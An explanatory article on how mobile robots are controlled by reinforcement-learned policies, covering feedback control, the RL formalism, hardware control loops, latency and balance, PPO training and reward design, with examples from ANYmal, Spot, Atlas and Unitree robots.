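# Mobile robots controlled by reinforcement learning: how they work, what they can do and how safe they are

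## Feedback, reinforcement learning and the two loops in a learning robot

With reinforcement learning, engineers produce a robot's controller by trial and error instead of writing it by hand. They put a neural network in control of a robot, usually a simulated one, score how the robot moves, and adjust the network until the score stops rising. The finished network, called a *policy*, then reads a real robot's sensors and commands its motors many times a second. Four-legged inspection robots, humanoids and some drones now use policies trained this way. These robots can be heavy, they work near people, and many fall over if their controller stops.

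The idea of a machine that senses, acts and senses again comes from control engineering and is much older than the idea of a policy, which comes from machine learning.

### Open and closed loops

Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* explains feedback with a simplified example of a car's cruise control, in which each extra degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each 1% of uphill slope takes away 5 mph. A designer who wants 65 mph could fix the throttle at 6.5 degrees. The car then does 65 on a level road, but on a 1% slope it slows to 60 and stays there, because nothing measures its speed. This is called open-loop control, meaning that the command to the engine does not depend on what the car is actually doing.

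Now let the controller read the speedometer and set the throttle to ten times the gap between the desired speed $r$ and the actual speed $y$. With a slope of $w$ per cent, the car settles at

$$y = \frac{100\,r - 5\,w}{101}.$$

The same hill now slows the car by about 0.05 mph, a 101-fold improvement, and the controller needed no information about the hill. This is closed-loop control, or feedback. The car settles slightly below the target speed, at 64.4 mph on the flat, because the throttle opens only if some error remains. Designers correct for this by setting the target slightly above the speed they want.

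The larger drawback of feedback is instability. Multiplying the error by a bigger number shrinks it further, but in a real system with delays, the correction can arrive late and too strong, and each correction then makes the next error worse. A familiar example is the squeal of a public-address system turned up too high. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to another control textbook, adds that feedback carries sensor noise into the machine's motion.

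Some machines are unstable without feedback. Pearson's example is the Segway, a two-wheeled scooter that falls over when its control is off. Most two-legged robots are also *actively balanced*, meaning that they stay upright only while the controller is working. Unlike switching off a car's cruise control, cutting the power to a standing robot of this kind makes it fall.

### State, action, reward and return

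In the cruise control example, a person chose the rule "multiply the error by ten". Nobody has a rule that short for a legged robot with twelve motors, whose feet keep hitting and leaving the ground. Reinforcement learning searches for the rule instead. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* gives the standard definitions needed to describe that search.

The *state* $s_t$ is a complete description of the robot and its surroundings at time step $t$. The *action* $a_t$ is what the controller commands at that step. The *policy* $\pi$ is the rule for choosing an action based on the state. In practice, it is a neural network whose weights are adjusted during training. The *reward* $r_t$ is a number that scores the step.

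A real robot never has the full state. It has an *observation*, the part that its sensors can supply. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 32 kg. Their observation held the direction of gravity, the height and velocity of the trunk, the angles and speeds of the joints, readings from 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier, the previous action and the operator's command. Part of that list is estimation. The robot has no sensor for joint speed, so software computes it from successive angles and gets a noisy answer, and it works out the trunk's height from the geometry of the legs on the assumption that the ground is flat. The action was a set of twelve target angles, one per joint. (Papers often write $s_t$ even where the policy receives only an observation.)

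Engineers define the reward, which is the only standard of good walking used in training. ANYmal's reward rose when its trunk moved at the commanded speed and fell when the robot wasted effort. If the trunk hit the ground or a joint went past its limit, the simulated run ended with a penalty.

Training tries to maximise the *expected return*:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

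Here $J(\pi)$ is the overall score of policy $\pi$. A trajectory $\tau$ is one complete run of states and actions $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}$ is the average over all runs possible under that policy, weighted by their probability. The sum adds up the rewards $r_t$ of one run. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps an endless sum finite.

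A common rule of thumb, given in Stanford's *RL Basics*, is that the sum effectively covers about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or roughly 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$. How long that is in seconds depends on the length of a step. Hwangbo and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.9988$ for walking and $0.993$ for getting up after a fall, but the getting-up policy trained with steps five times as long. A reward therefore lost half its weight after similar times, 5.77 seconds for walking and 4.93 seconds for getting up. Walking policies trained with a half-life of about two seconds performed almost as well, but the robot's posture was less natural.

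The probability of a run has a formula of its own, and it is worth a look because much of the trouble with these robots starts there:

$$P(\tau \mid \pi) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t)\;\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

A run of $T$ steps begins in a state drawn from the starting distribution $\rho_0$. At each step, the policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ selects an action, and the transition distribution $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t)$ determines the next state. The simulator defines $P$ during training in simulation, and real physics defines it on the robot, while the policy stays the same. Any difference between the two versions of $P$ is part of the *simulation-to-reality gap*, so a policy with an excellent $J$ in the simulator can have a poor one on a wet floor.

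Because $J$ is an average, a policy that walks smoothly but falls badly once in ten thousand runs can score higher than a clumsier one that never falls. Engineers can raise the penalty for falling, but the formula does not limit how bad the worst run can be.

### The control loop and the learning loop

These systems have two loops that run at very different speeds. In the *control loop*, the robot senses, acts and senses the result. In the *learning loop*, engineers or software use recorded experience to change the policy.

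ANYmal's control loop ran the walking policy 200 times a second, and each pass through the network took about 25 millionths of a second on one processor thread. In their survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) count it among the method's main attractions that the heavy computation happens beforehand and the robot only has to evaluate the network. Evaluating the network doesn't change its weights, and engineers call a policy whose weights stay fixed *frozen*. Hwangbo and colleagues ran theirs unmodified for more than three months, despite wear, equipment changes of about 2 kg and a replacement drive with a spring three times as stiff.

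A frozen policy can still adjust to circumstances. Boston Dynamics' *Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work* describes how the company's humanoid, Atlas, lifts a refrigerator. The company trained the policy on a very large number of simulated refrigerators. When Atlas lifts the real one, the policy uses measurements from the robot's joints to respond to an unfamiliar weight or grip. This happens entirely inside the control loop, as when cruise control responds to a hill, although reports often call it learning.

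Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* gives the clearest public account of the learning loop, using Spot, the company's four-legged inspection robot. An internal fleet of Spots walks around the clock, over 2,000 hours a week in total, and uploads its logs. When a robot falls, engineers try to recreate the fall in simulation and add it to the training or test material. They retrain the policy, check it in simulation against hundreds of situations that the current software already handles well, run it on the internal fleet, and then send it to customers in a software update. People are involved at every stage, and each cycle needs thousands of hours of robot operation. The loop is also limited because only falls that the simulator can reproduce become training material.

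Other researchers let the robot keep learning from its own experience, without that pause for inspection. In the Stanford lecture *Reinforcement Learning on Legged Robots*, Tan (2023) names the amount of data, human supervision and safety as the difficulties of training on hardware. Safety is a concern because, according to Hwangbo and colleagues, a controller can behave suddenly and chaotically during training.

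The two loops raise different safety questions. For the control loop, the question is whether this particular network, with these sensors and delays, keeps the robot within its limits in the situations it will meet. That is hard to answer, but the network stays fixed, so testers can evaluate the exact weights that the customer will run. For the learning loop, the question is whether last month's test still applies after retraining. Retraining a robot for slippery floors can make it worse on stairs, which is why Boston Dynamics checks so many situations that the robot already handled well. A mistake in the learning loop also reaches every robot that installs the update.

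### From hand-written physics to learned policies

For most of the history of legged robots, engineers designed controllers by hand instead of training them. In the 1980s the roboticist Marc Raibert showed that simple feedback rules could keep machines with one, two and four legs moving and upright. Later designs split the problem into modules. One module treated the robot as a point mass on a weightless leg and calculated where the next foot should land, another planned a path for the foot, and a third made the joints follow that path. Skilled engineers spent months tuning these controllers and often had to start again for a new manoeuvre.

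*Model predictive control* automated more of this. The controller uses a physics model of the robot to make many predictions of the near future, then picks the commands with the best predicted outcome. Spot's version worked well, evaluating dozens of predictions in under a millisecond and going hundreds of hours between falls. Boston Dynamics says it moved to learned controllers because the parallel predictions used a lot of the onboard computing power, and each fix for a new kind of failure risked making the robot's behaviour worse elsewhere.

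In their survey, Ha and colleagues trace reinforcement learning for walking robots back more than two decades, but the early versions mostly tuned a few numbers in a controller designed by a person. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme called Learning Locomotion in which six teams received identical small robots and had to make them cross rough ground. Four teams had succeeded by the time it ended in 2009, and learning made up only a small part of their software. Ha and colleagues credit the faster progress that came later to deep neural networks, fast simulators and cheaper, better hardware.

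The ANYmal policies of 2019 were among the first strong results of that combination on a large legged machine. (Tan and colleagues had transferred simulated training to Minitaur, a smaller robot with simpler motors, the year before.) The walking policy trained for nine days of simulated time in four hours on a desktop computer. On the same random commands, its average speed error was 0.143 metres per second, against 0.231 for the best existing controller on that robot, and it used less power. A separate policy raised ANYmal's speed record from 1.2 to 1.5 metres per second, and a third got the robot back on its feet from all nine awkward positions that the researchers tried. Each policy did one job, and the trials lasted minutes at most. They showed that the approach could beat careful hand design on a demanding robot, but they were too short to measure how often such a policy fails over months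 of work.

In February 2025 Boston Dynamics, best known for controlling its robots without reinforcement learning, announced an agreement with the Robotics and AI Institute, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to build a shared reinforcement learning pipeline for the electric version of Atlas (Boston Dynamics, 2025). The partners wanted to transfer agile movement from simulation to hardware, combine walking with handling objects such as doors and levers, and use the robot's whole body for heavy loads. They had previously worked together on a kit that lets researchers train their own policies for Spot. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) reports speeds above 5.2 metres per second, more than three times the maximum of the standard controller.

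The agreement is weaker evidence of an industry-wide verdict than it may seem, because it came from closely linked organisations pooling their work. Raibert founded Boston Dynamics and directs the institute, and according to The Robot Report's *Robotics & AI Institute, Boston Dynamics to make humanoids more useful* (2025), the carmaker Hyundai bought the company and then launched the institute with $400 million. The agreement still carries some weight, because these organisations had decades of model-based expertise to fall back on and Spot's customers were already running a partly learned controller. Results came quickly. In March 2025 RAI Institute's *Reinforcement Learning Accelerates Humanoid Behavior Production* (2025) showed Atlas performing manoeuvres based on recorded human motion, each trained on about 150 million simulator runs and used on the robot without further training. In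 November 2026 Boston Dynamics was still using the method to test the limits of the hardware, this time on an Atlas with wheels in place of feet. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026) describes this version as a research platform that will not go on sale.

### A map of the system

The parts below run from the motors upwards, with the learning loop at the bottom because it usually sits outside the robot.

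| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Body | Motors, gears and joints move the robot; sensors measure angles, tilt and surroundings |
| Joint controllers | Turn each target angle into a motor torque |
| Policy | Computes the targets from the latest observation |
| Safety filter | Checks the policy's commands and changes those predicted to break a safety constraint, such as a minimum distance from a person |
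| Recovery policy | Takes over to bring the robot back to a safe state |
| Command source | An operator's joystick or a route planner; sets direction, speed and turning rate |
| Directing model | Takes camera images and instructions in words and produces movements or goals for the parts below it |
| Learning loop | Logs, simulator, reward and retraining; delivers a new policy |

Not every robot has all of these, and the safety filter and recovery policy in particular are optional. The directing model also tends to be trained differently from the policy. For Atlas, Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute are developing what they call large behaviour models, which learn skills from human demonstrations. According to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*, staff provide these demonstrations by guiding the robot through a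 task with virtual-reality headsets or by wearing motion-capture suits. A humanoid can therefore contain one network trained to copy people and another trained by trial and error.

The learned policy can also sit above a model predictive controller, as it does on Spot. There the policy handles the part of the stepping strategy that engineers found hard to program, and the older physics-based software still works out the movements.

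## The robot's body and one cycle of its control loop

The Go2, a four-legged robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, has three motors in each leg. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) ran a walking policy on the robot 50 times a second, so each cycle of the control loop took 20 milliseconds.

### From sensor readings to target angles

At the start of each cycle, an encoder in every joint measures the joint's angle. In the trunk, an inertial measurement unit measures how fast the trunk is turning, with a gyroscope, and its acceleration, with an accelerometer. None of these sensors measures tilt directly. When the robot is at rest, the accelerometer shows which way is down, but every footfall jolts it. Jolts affect the gyroscope less, but adding up its readings to get an angle also adds up their small errors. Software therefore combines the two sensors' readings to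 estimate the trunk's orientation. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) lists the other sensors in use: depth cameras and laser scanners for the terrain, and contact or force sensors in the feet. Touch-sensitive skin is still rare because it wears out and is hard to build into a robot.

The software then assembles the observation. On the Go2 this contains 45 numbers: three for the trunk's turning rate, three for the direction of gravity, three for the commanded velocities, and twelve each for the joint angles, the joint speeds and the previous action. A laser scanner adds 143 terrain heights, on a grid of 13 by 11 points spaced 8 cm apart. In the hardware trials, a motion-capture system in the laboratory supplied the robot's position for this map, so the trials did not test the drift that an onboard position estimate would add.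 Some observations also include a clock signal. The humanoid policy in *GaitSpan* (2026) receives the sine and cosine of a phase that repeats with every stride, which helps it learn a regular gait.

The network that processes these numbers is small. Frey and colleagues put typical walking policies below 10 million parameters, while large language models have billions. *Beyond Fixed Visual History* (2026) describes a policy with about 0.9 million parameters that also processes depth images. On a desktop graphics card in a separate workstation, a pass through the network took 1.2 milliseconds on average and less than 1.5 milliseconds in 95% of cases, out of the 20 milliseconds available. These times exclude communication and image preparation.

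The Go2 network outputs twelve numbers. Software scales them and adds them to the joint angles of a normal standing pose to get the target angles. A network could command torques directly, but according to Frey and colleagues, target angles make trial and error easier during training.

### From target angle to torque

A controller at each joint turns the target angle $q^*$ into a motor torque $\tau$:

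$$\tau = K_p\,(q^* - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $q$ is the measured angle and $\dot{q}$ is the joint's speed. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, and the stiffness $K_p$ sets how hard it pulls. The second term resists motion, like the damper in a car's suspension, and $K_d$ sets how strongly. Engineers call this proportional-derivative (PD) control. *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026) gives a fuller form of this law, with $K_d(\dot{q}^* - \dot{q})$ as the second term. The target speed $\dot{q}^*$ is zero on that robot, as it usually is with learned policies, so the second term only damps motion.

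Take a joint with $K_p = 40$ N·m/rad and $K_d = 1$ N·m·s/rad. The target is 0.1 rad (about 6°) ahead, and the joint is already moving towards it at 2 rad/s. The torque is

$$\tau = 40 \times 0.1 - 1 \times 2 = 4 - 2 = 2\ \text{N·m}.$$

If the speed stays the same, the joint moves 0.04 rad before the next policy cycle. The error is then 0.06 rad, and the joint controller has reduced the torque to 2.4 − 2 = 0.4 N·m without a new command from the network.

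Like the cruise control that settled at 64.4 mph, this law leaves an error whenever the joint carries a load. To hold still against a weight that exerts 10 N·m of torque, the same joint needs a gap of 0.25 rad, or about 14°, between its target and actual angles. Policies learn to allow for this gap, so they often set target angles that the joint never reaches.

Stiffness varies widely between joints. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) lists the manufacturer's default settings for the G1, a small Unitree humanoid, as a $K_p$ of 300 and a $K_d$ of 6 at the knee, but 40 and 2 at the ankle. With the ankle's damping of 2, the joint in the example would receive no torque. Stiffness can also change during a stride. In *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning Walking Including Stairs*, a project on the Go2, the network outputs a stiffness for each leg along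 with the twelve targets, and legs stiffen on the ground and soften as they swing. The project also lets each target change by at most 0.1 rad per policy cycle, which limits the sudden change in torque to 4 N·m at a stiffness of 40.

Other teams build the motor's strength into the scaling of the network's output. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) multiplies each output by

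$$\alpha = 0.25\,\frac{\tau_{\max}}{K_p},$$

where $\tau_{\max}$ is the joint's maximum torque. An output of 1 then shifts the target by an angle worth a quarter of that maximum. This keeps ordinary commands within the motor's reach, but it is not a hard limit, because an output of 5 would still command more torque than the motor has.

The joint controller runs faster than the policy. On the Go2, a 500 Hz loop sends the latest targets to the robot ten times for each time the policy runs. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pairs a 50 Hz policy with a 200 Hz joint controller on the G1. Frey and colleagues give typical rates of roughly 200 to 1,000 Hz for joint control, 50 to 200 Hz for walking and under 30 Hz for planning a route or interpreting a scene. The joints must respond quickly because a foot's impact with the ground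 lasts milliseconds, whereas the trunk is heavy and changes course more slowly.

The torque turns the joint, the foot pushes on the ground, and the ground's reaction force accelerates the trunk. The encoders and the inertial unit measure the new motion, and the next cycle begins.

### Motors that yield when pushed

The joint law works only if the motor delivers the torque that the law computes, and for a long time that was difficult in a legged robot. Ordinary electric motors spin fast and produce little torque, so designers added gears with a high ratio. A gear ratio of $N$ multiplies the motor's torque by $N$, but it multiplies the rotor's inertia at the joint by $N^2$, which is a factor of 10,000 for a 100:1 ratio. These gears also add so much friction that pushing on the leg doesn't turn the motor. When the foot strikes the ground, the gears take the shock, and in a running quadruped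 the force can reach three times the body weight.

Designers tried several remedies. ANYmal has a spring behind the gears in each joint. The spring softens impacts, but it slows the joint's response and is hard to model, which is a drawback for a policy that learns in simulation. Torque sensors let the controller correct for friction, but Ha and colleagues point out that hard impacts can damage them. Hydraulics gave BigDog and the earlier versions of Atlas great power for their weight, but they were noisy, leaked oil and were expensive to maintain.

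The solution that spread was a wide, flat electric motor with a low gear ratio. *Stanford Doggo* (2019), which describes an open-source quadruped, defines the arrangement as a single gear stage with a ratio below 10:1 and calls it quasi-direct drive. At 8:1 the rotor's inertia counts only 64 times, and the leg gives way when something pushes it. Friction is also low enough for a simple formula to hold:

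$$\tau \approx N\,k_t\,I$$

The torque at the joint is the gear ratio times the motor's torque constant $k_t$ times the current $I$. Electronics can measure and control current precisely, so the robot can control torque accurately without a torque sensor. This helps learned control because the motor is easier to simulate and the leg tolerates mistimed footfalls from an imperfect policy.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, taught a one-legged hopping robot to do a front flip, but impacts in early hardware tests broke a gear. They also had to account for how a motor's available torque falls as it spins faster, which simple simulators ignore.

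Battery capacity also limits onboard computing. *Enabling Remote Whole-Body Control with 5G Edge Computing* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) gives the capacity of a battery like ANYmal's as about 650 watt-hours. A high-end graphics card of the time drew more than 250 watts, so the card alone would have emptied the battery within about 2.6 hours. ANYmal's walking policy needed only a single processor thread.

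### Three current humanoids

The same kind of motor is now in humanoids that a university department or a wealthy hobbyist can afford. Unitree publishes specifications for its R1, G1 and H2. Prices exclude tax and shipping.

| Robot | Height | Mass | Joints | Peak torque | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1.23 m | 27–29 kg | 20–26 | Not listed for the legs | From $4,900 |
| G1 | 1.32 m | About 35 kg | 23 | 90 N·m (knee) | From $13,500 |
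| H2 | 1.82 m | About 70 kg | 31 | 360 N·m (leg) | On request |

For comparison, Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) gives a height of 1.9 m, a mass of 90 kg and 56 joints.

A G1 standing on one bent leg with its weight 0.2 m behind the knee needs about 69 N·m to hold the pose, so 90 N·m leaves a moderate reserve. The H2 has four times the torque, but it is twice as heavy and its legs are 1.7 times as long, so it needs most of the extra torque to carry its larger body. These figures are maxima for the strongest joint. They do not show how long the motor can sustain that torque before it overheats, or how much torque is available at high speed.

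### What delay does to a balancing body

Every step of the cycle takes time. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) defines latency as the time from capturing a sensor measurement until the resulting command takes effect. This includes sensing, estimation, the neural network's computation, communication and the motor's response. Variation in latency is called jitter. Many simulators pause the physics while the network computes, so a policy trained in one may run with a delay for the first time on the real robot.

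A standing robot is roughly an upside-down pendulum. If its mass sits at height $h$ above its feet, gravity increases a small lean $\theta$ according to

$$\ddot{\theta} = \frac{g}{h}\,\theta, \qquad \theta(t) \approx \theta_0\, e^{t/T}, \qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}.$$

With $h = 0.9$ m and $g = 9.81$ m/s², the time constant $T$ is about 0.30 seconds. Once a fall is under way, the lean therefore grows by about 14% in 40 milliseconds (from 2° to 2.3°, for example) and 2.7-fold in 0.3 seconds (from 2° to 5.4°). If the body starts from rest, the lean grows more slowly at first, by about 1% in 40 milliseconds and 53% in 0.3 seconds. Shorter bodies fall faster, and with the mass 0.1 m up, $T$ is only 0.10 seconds.

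Beyond a certain delay, simple feedback cannot keep a pendulum upright, however well it is tuned. *Virtual stick balancing* gives this limit for PD control as the period of the pendulum when it hangs down and swings, divided by $\pi\sqrt{2}$. For a point mass, the limit is $\sqrt{2}\,T$, or about 0.43 seconds at a height of 0.9 m.

People balance close to that limit. The nervous system takes about 100 to 160 milliseconds to correct a sway, according to *Learning to stand with unexpected sensorimotor delays* (Rasman, Forbes and colleagues, 2021). The researchers strapped volunteers to a motorised backboard that moved like a pendulum in response to pressure from their feet, and added further delay. With 200 milliseconds or more of added delay, every volunteer exceeded the permitted lean at least once a minute. A second group practised with an added 400 milliseconds for 100 minutes over five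 days. The share of time they stayed within the limits rose from 64% in the first minute to 97% in the last, although they still swayed far more than normal. Their total delay was longer than the simple formula allows, so they were probably predicting the effect of their own movements instead of only reacting to the latest sensation.

Robots usually fail well before the formula's limit. Zhu and colleagues simulated a humanoid with 37 joints whose entire balance controller ran on a remote server. According to the summary in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), the robot tolerated a constant delay of 40 milliseconds when balancing but only 3 when walking. When the researchers moved the error correction onto the robot and left the slow, computationally demanding part of the calculation on the server, the limits rose to 90 and 25 milliseconds. This was a model-based controller that sent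 torques over the network, so its figures do not carry over directly to a learned policy, but learned systems already use the same remedy. The fast joint feedback stays on the robot, and only the slower targets depend on the network.

A policy's tolerance for delay also depends on its gait. Kordos and colleagues compared two Go2 policies in simulation, both trained without delay. One made the robot trot with at least one foot always on the ground, and the other made it bound, spending about a quarter of its time in the air. With 20 milliseconds of added delay, the average speed error rose from 0.19 to 0.26 metres per second for the trotting policy and from 0.17 to 0.47 for the bounding policy. In one run over rough ground, the bounding robot tipped over after about five seconds. Without delay, it had performed better than the trotting robot on difficult terrain.

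Training with sensor delay helps a controller cope with it. *Reflex* (2026) tested a humanoid controller for catching objects. With 60 milliseconds of extra delay in its vision, the controller caught 72.7% of objects if its training had included varied delays and 65.8% if it had not. When given exact positions instead of camera images, the controller trained with delays caught more at 60 milliseconds of extra delay than at zero (91.9% against 82.7%), because it had learned to aim ahead by the delay it was used to. At 120 milliseconds, beyond the range used in training, success with camera images fell to about 30% for both versions.

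### A $300 robot with its own rhythm

One result from July 2026 seems to conflict with these numbers. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus, 2026) reports a walking policy that withstood 320 milliseconds of added latency. The robot was the Mini Pupper 2, a $300 quadruped with $8 motors that provide only noisy position readings. Commands take effect after 76 milliseconds, compared with under 5 for the $200 to $500 motors on typical research robots.

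At 50 commands a second, nearly four commands are on their way at any moment. To choose the next one well, a controller needs the current state $s_t$ and also the $k$ commands that have not yet taken effect:

$$\tilde{s}_t = (s_t,\, a_{t-1},\, a_{t-2},\, \dots,\, a_{t-k})$$

The researchers trained four kinds of network with this delay in the simulator. A plain network, whose output depends only on the current observation, learned to walk only when they introduced the difficulties gradually. An LSTM, a type of network with internal memory, learned to walk without this gradual introduction. The other two, a simpler memory network and a transformer, did not learn a stable gait within the training budget.

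The LSTM developed its own rhythm without a built-in oscillator or a clock like the one in *GaitSpan*. Its internal state moved around a closed loop, and each trip around the loop produced one stride. Biologists call a neural circuit that generates its own rhythm a central pattern generator, and the spinal cords of vertebrates contain them.

A loop of this kind, which draws nearby states back onto itself, is a *stable limit cycle*. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration*, analyse walking this way, by looking at the robot once per stride. If $x_k$ is the deviation from the regular gait at stride $k$, then near the cycle

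$$x_{k+1} \approx \lambda\, x_k,$$

and the gait is stable if $\lambda$, here simplified to a single number, lies between −1 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a disturbance shrinks to an eighth in three strides. Since the same movement keeps coming round, the next command follows mostly from the previous ones, and a late joint reading does little harm.

On the real robot, the researchers disconnected the joint readings and used a second small network to predict the joint angles instead. Joint speed had been the worst reading, because software had to compute it from angles measured 0.04 seconds apart, which multiplied the position noise by more than 25. In simulation, that much noise disturbed the gait more than having no reading at all. Only six of the 60 numbers in the control network's observation came from real sensors, all of them from the inertial unit, and the network used these to adjust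 the rhythm for balance. The robot walked forwards, backwards and sideways and turned on command. Its control network ran half as often as in training, and its stride rate fell from 5.3 to 2.8 per second, about what one would expect if the network's updates set the rhythm.

The 320-millisecond figure comes from a narrower test. Weddington and colleagues took observations from the training simulator, delayed the joint readings by 320 milliseconds on top of the usual 76, and examined the commands each network produced. At 5.3 strides a second, the extra delay made the readings another 1.7 strides out of date. The LSTM's commands kept their rhythm and size, while the plain network's shrank to about a third the size of the LSTM's. The test added no extra delay to the tilt readings and did not include pushing the robot.

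So the experiment shows that a gait can continue without fresh information about the legs. Recovering from a shove is a separate problem, because the controller cannot use an internal rhythm to predict one. If the tilt reading also came 320 milliseconds late, the lean of a robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the ground would almost triple before its controller began to respond.

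## Training a policy in simulation

A policy begins training with random weights, so the simulated robot it controls twitches and falls over almost at once. Some twitches happen to keep the robot up a little longer, and training makes those more likely. This process repeats thousands of times. The usual training method is *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI, 2017) introduced PPO as a simpler replacement for an older method that used more complicated mathematics to keep each change to the network small.

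### One round of PPO

During training, the network does not output exact target angles. For each joint it outputs the centre of a bell curve, and the software draws the actual target at random from that curve. Two robots in the same state therefore try slightly different movements, which gives the algorithm something to compare. One round then goes as follows:

1. Thousands of simulated robots run the current policy for a short stretch, often less than a second, while the software records every observation, action and reward.
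2. For each recorded action, the software estimates how much better or worse than expected things turned out.
3. It changes the weights so that the better actions become more probable and the worse ones less, going through the same recordings several times.
4. It throws the recordings away and starts again with the new policy.

The second step needs an expectation to compare with, and a second network, the *critic*, supplies it. The critic learns to predict the return from a given state, written $V(s)$. The surprise in a single step is

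$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Suppose the critic predicts a return of 150, the robot earns a reward of 1.8, and it lands in a state for which the critic predicts 152. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the surprise is $1.8 + 150.48 - 150 = 2.28$, so the step went better than expected. An action can also pay off later, as when a well-placed foot prevents a stumble half a stride on, so PPO adds up the surprises that follow:

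$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The total $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated *advantage* of the action. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight on later surprises shrinks. The sum stops at the end of the recorded stretch, and the critic's last prediction stands in for the rewards after that.

Engineers discard the critic after training, so it can use information that no real sensor supplies. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives its critic the pose of every part of the robot's body relative to a reference point such as the torso.

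The third step is where PPO differs from its predecessors. Let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights, and let $u_t(\theta)$ be the probability of a recorded action under the changed network divided by its probability when the robot took it. A ratio of 1.2 means that the action has become 20% more probable. PPO maximises

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(u_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\;\; \operatorname{clip}(u_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big].$$

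The average $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ runs over all the recorded steps. The first term inside the minimum, $u_t\hat{A}_t$, grows when good actions become more probable and bad ones less. The second term is the same product with the ratio $u_t$ held between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, typically 0.8 and 1.2. For an action with an advantage of +2, raising the ratio from 1 to 1.2 lifts the objective from 2 to 2.4. At a ratio of 1.5 the objective is still 2.4, so raising the ratio beyond 1.2 gains nothing. For an action with an advantage of −2, the gain likewise stops once the ratio has fallen to 0.8.

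Taking the minimum matters when an update moves an action's probability in the wrong direction. All actions share the same weights, so an update that improves the probability of one action can also make a bad one more probable. If the ratio of the action with advantage −2 has risen to 1.5, the two terms are −3 and −2.4. The minimum is −3, the unclipped term, so training still pushes the action's probability back down at full strength.

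The clip lets training safely reuse the same recordings several times. Without it, repeated passes can change the policy so much that the robots start falling, and the next batch of recordings then consists mostly of falls. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. With no limit, the average was −0.39, because on one task the trained policy was far worse than a random one. Penalising large changes instead of clipping gave averages between 0.62 and 0.74.

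With clipping, moving an action's probability past the limit no longer improves the training objective, but updates to the shared weights can still move it further.

### The parts of a walking reward

PPO trains a policy to maximise whatever reward the engineers define. *SafeGuard ASF* (Nguyen Canh, Tran Viet and colleagues, 2026) describes a Unitree G1 intended to patrol unmanned factories and look for fires, overheated pipes and intruders. The reward used to train it to walk has seven terms.

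| Part | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | $1.5\,\exp(-\lVert v - v^*\rVert^2 / 0.25)$ | Match the commanded speed $v^*$ |
| Turning | $0.5\,\exp(-(\omega - \omega^*)^2 / 0.25)$ | Match the commanded turning rate $\omega^*$ |
| Energy | $-w_1 \lVert \tau \rVert^2$ | Use little motor torque |
| Smoothness | $-w_2 \lVert \ddot{q} \rVert^2$ | Avoid jerky joint movement |
| Foot slip | $-w_3 \lVert v_{\text{foot}} \rVert^2$, during contact | Keep a planted foot still |
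| Posture | $w_4\,(g_z + 1)$ | Keep the trunk upright |
| Foot height | $w_5\,\exp(-\lVert h - h^*\rVert^2)$ | Lift the feet to a set height $h^*$ |

If the target speed is 1.0 m/s and the robot moves at 0.8 m/s, the squared error is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and the exponential in the speed term is $\exp(-0.04/0.25) = \exp(-0.16) \approx 0.85$. Multiplying this by the term's weight of 1.5 gives a reward of 1.28 out of a possible 1.5. The exponential is 0.96 at 0.9 m/s, 0.37 at 0.5 m/s and 0.02 when the robot stands still.

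The robot therefore loses 0.22 in reward per step by walking at 0.8 m/s. If the slower pace reduces the torque and other penalties by more than 0.22 per step, it earns more total reward, and PPO will tend to produce a policy that walks too slowly. The weights determine this trade-off, and engineers spend much of their time adjusting them.

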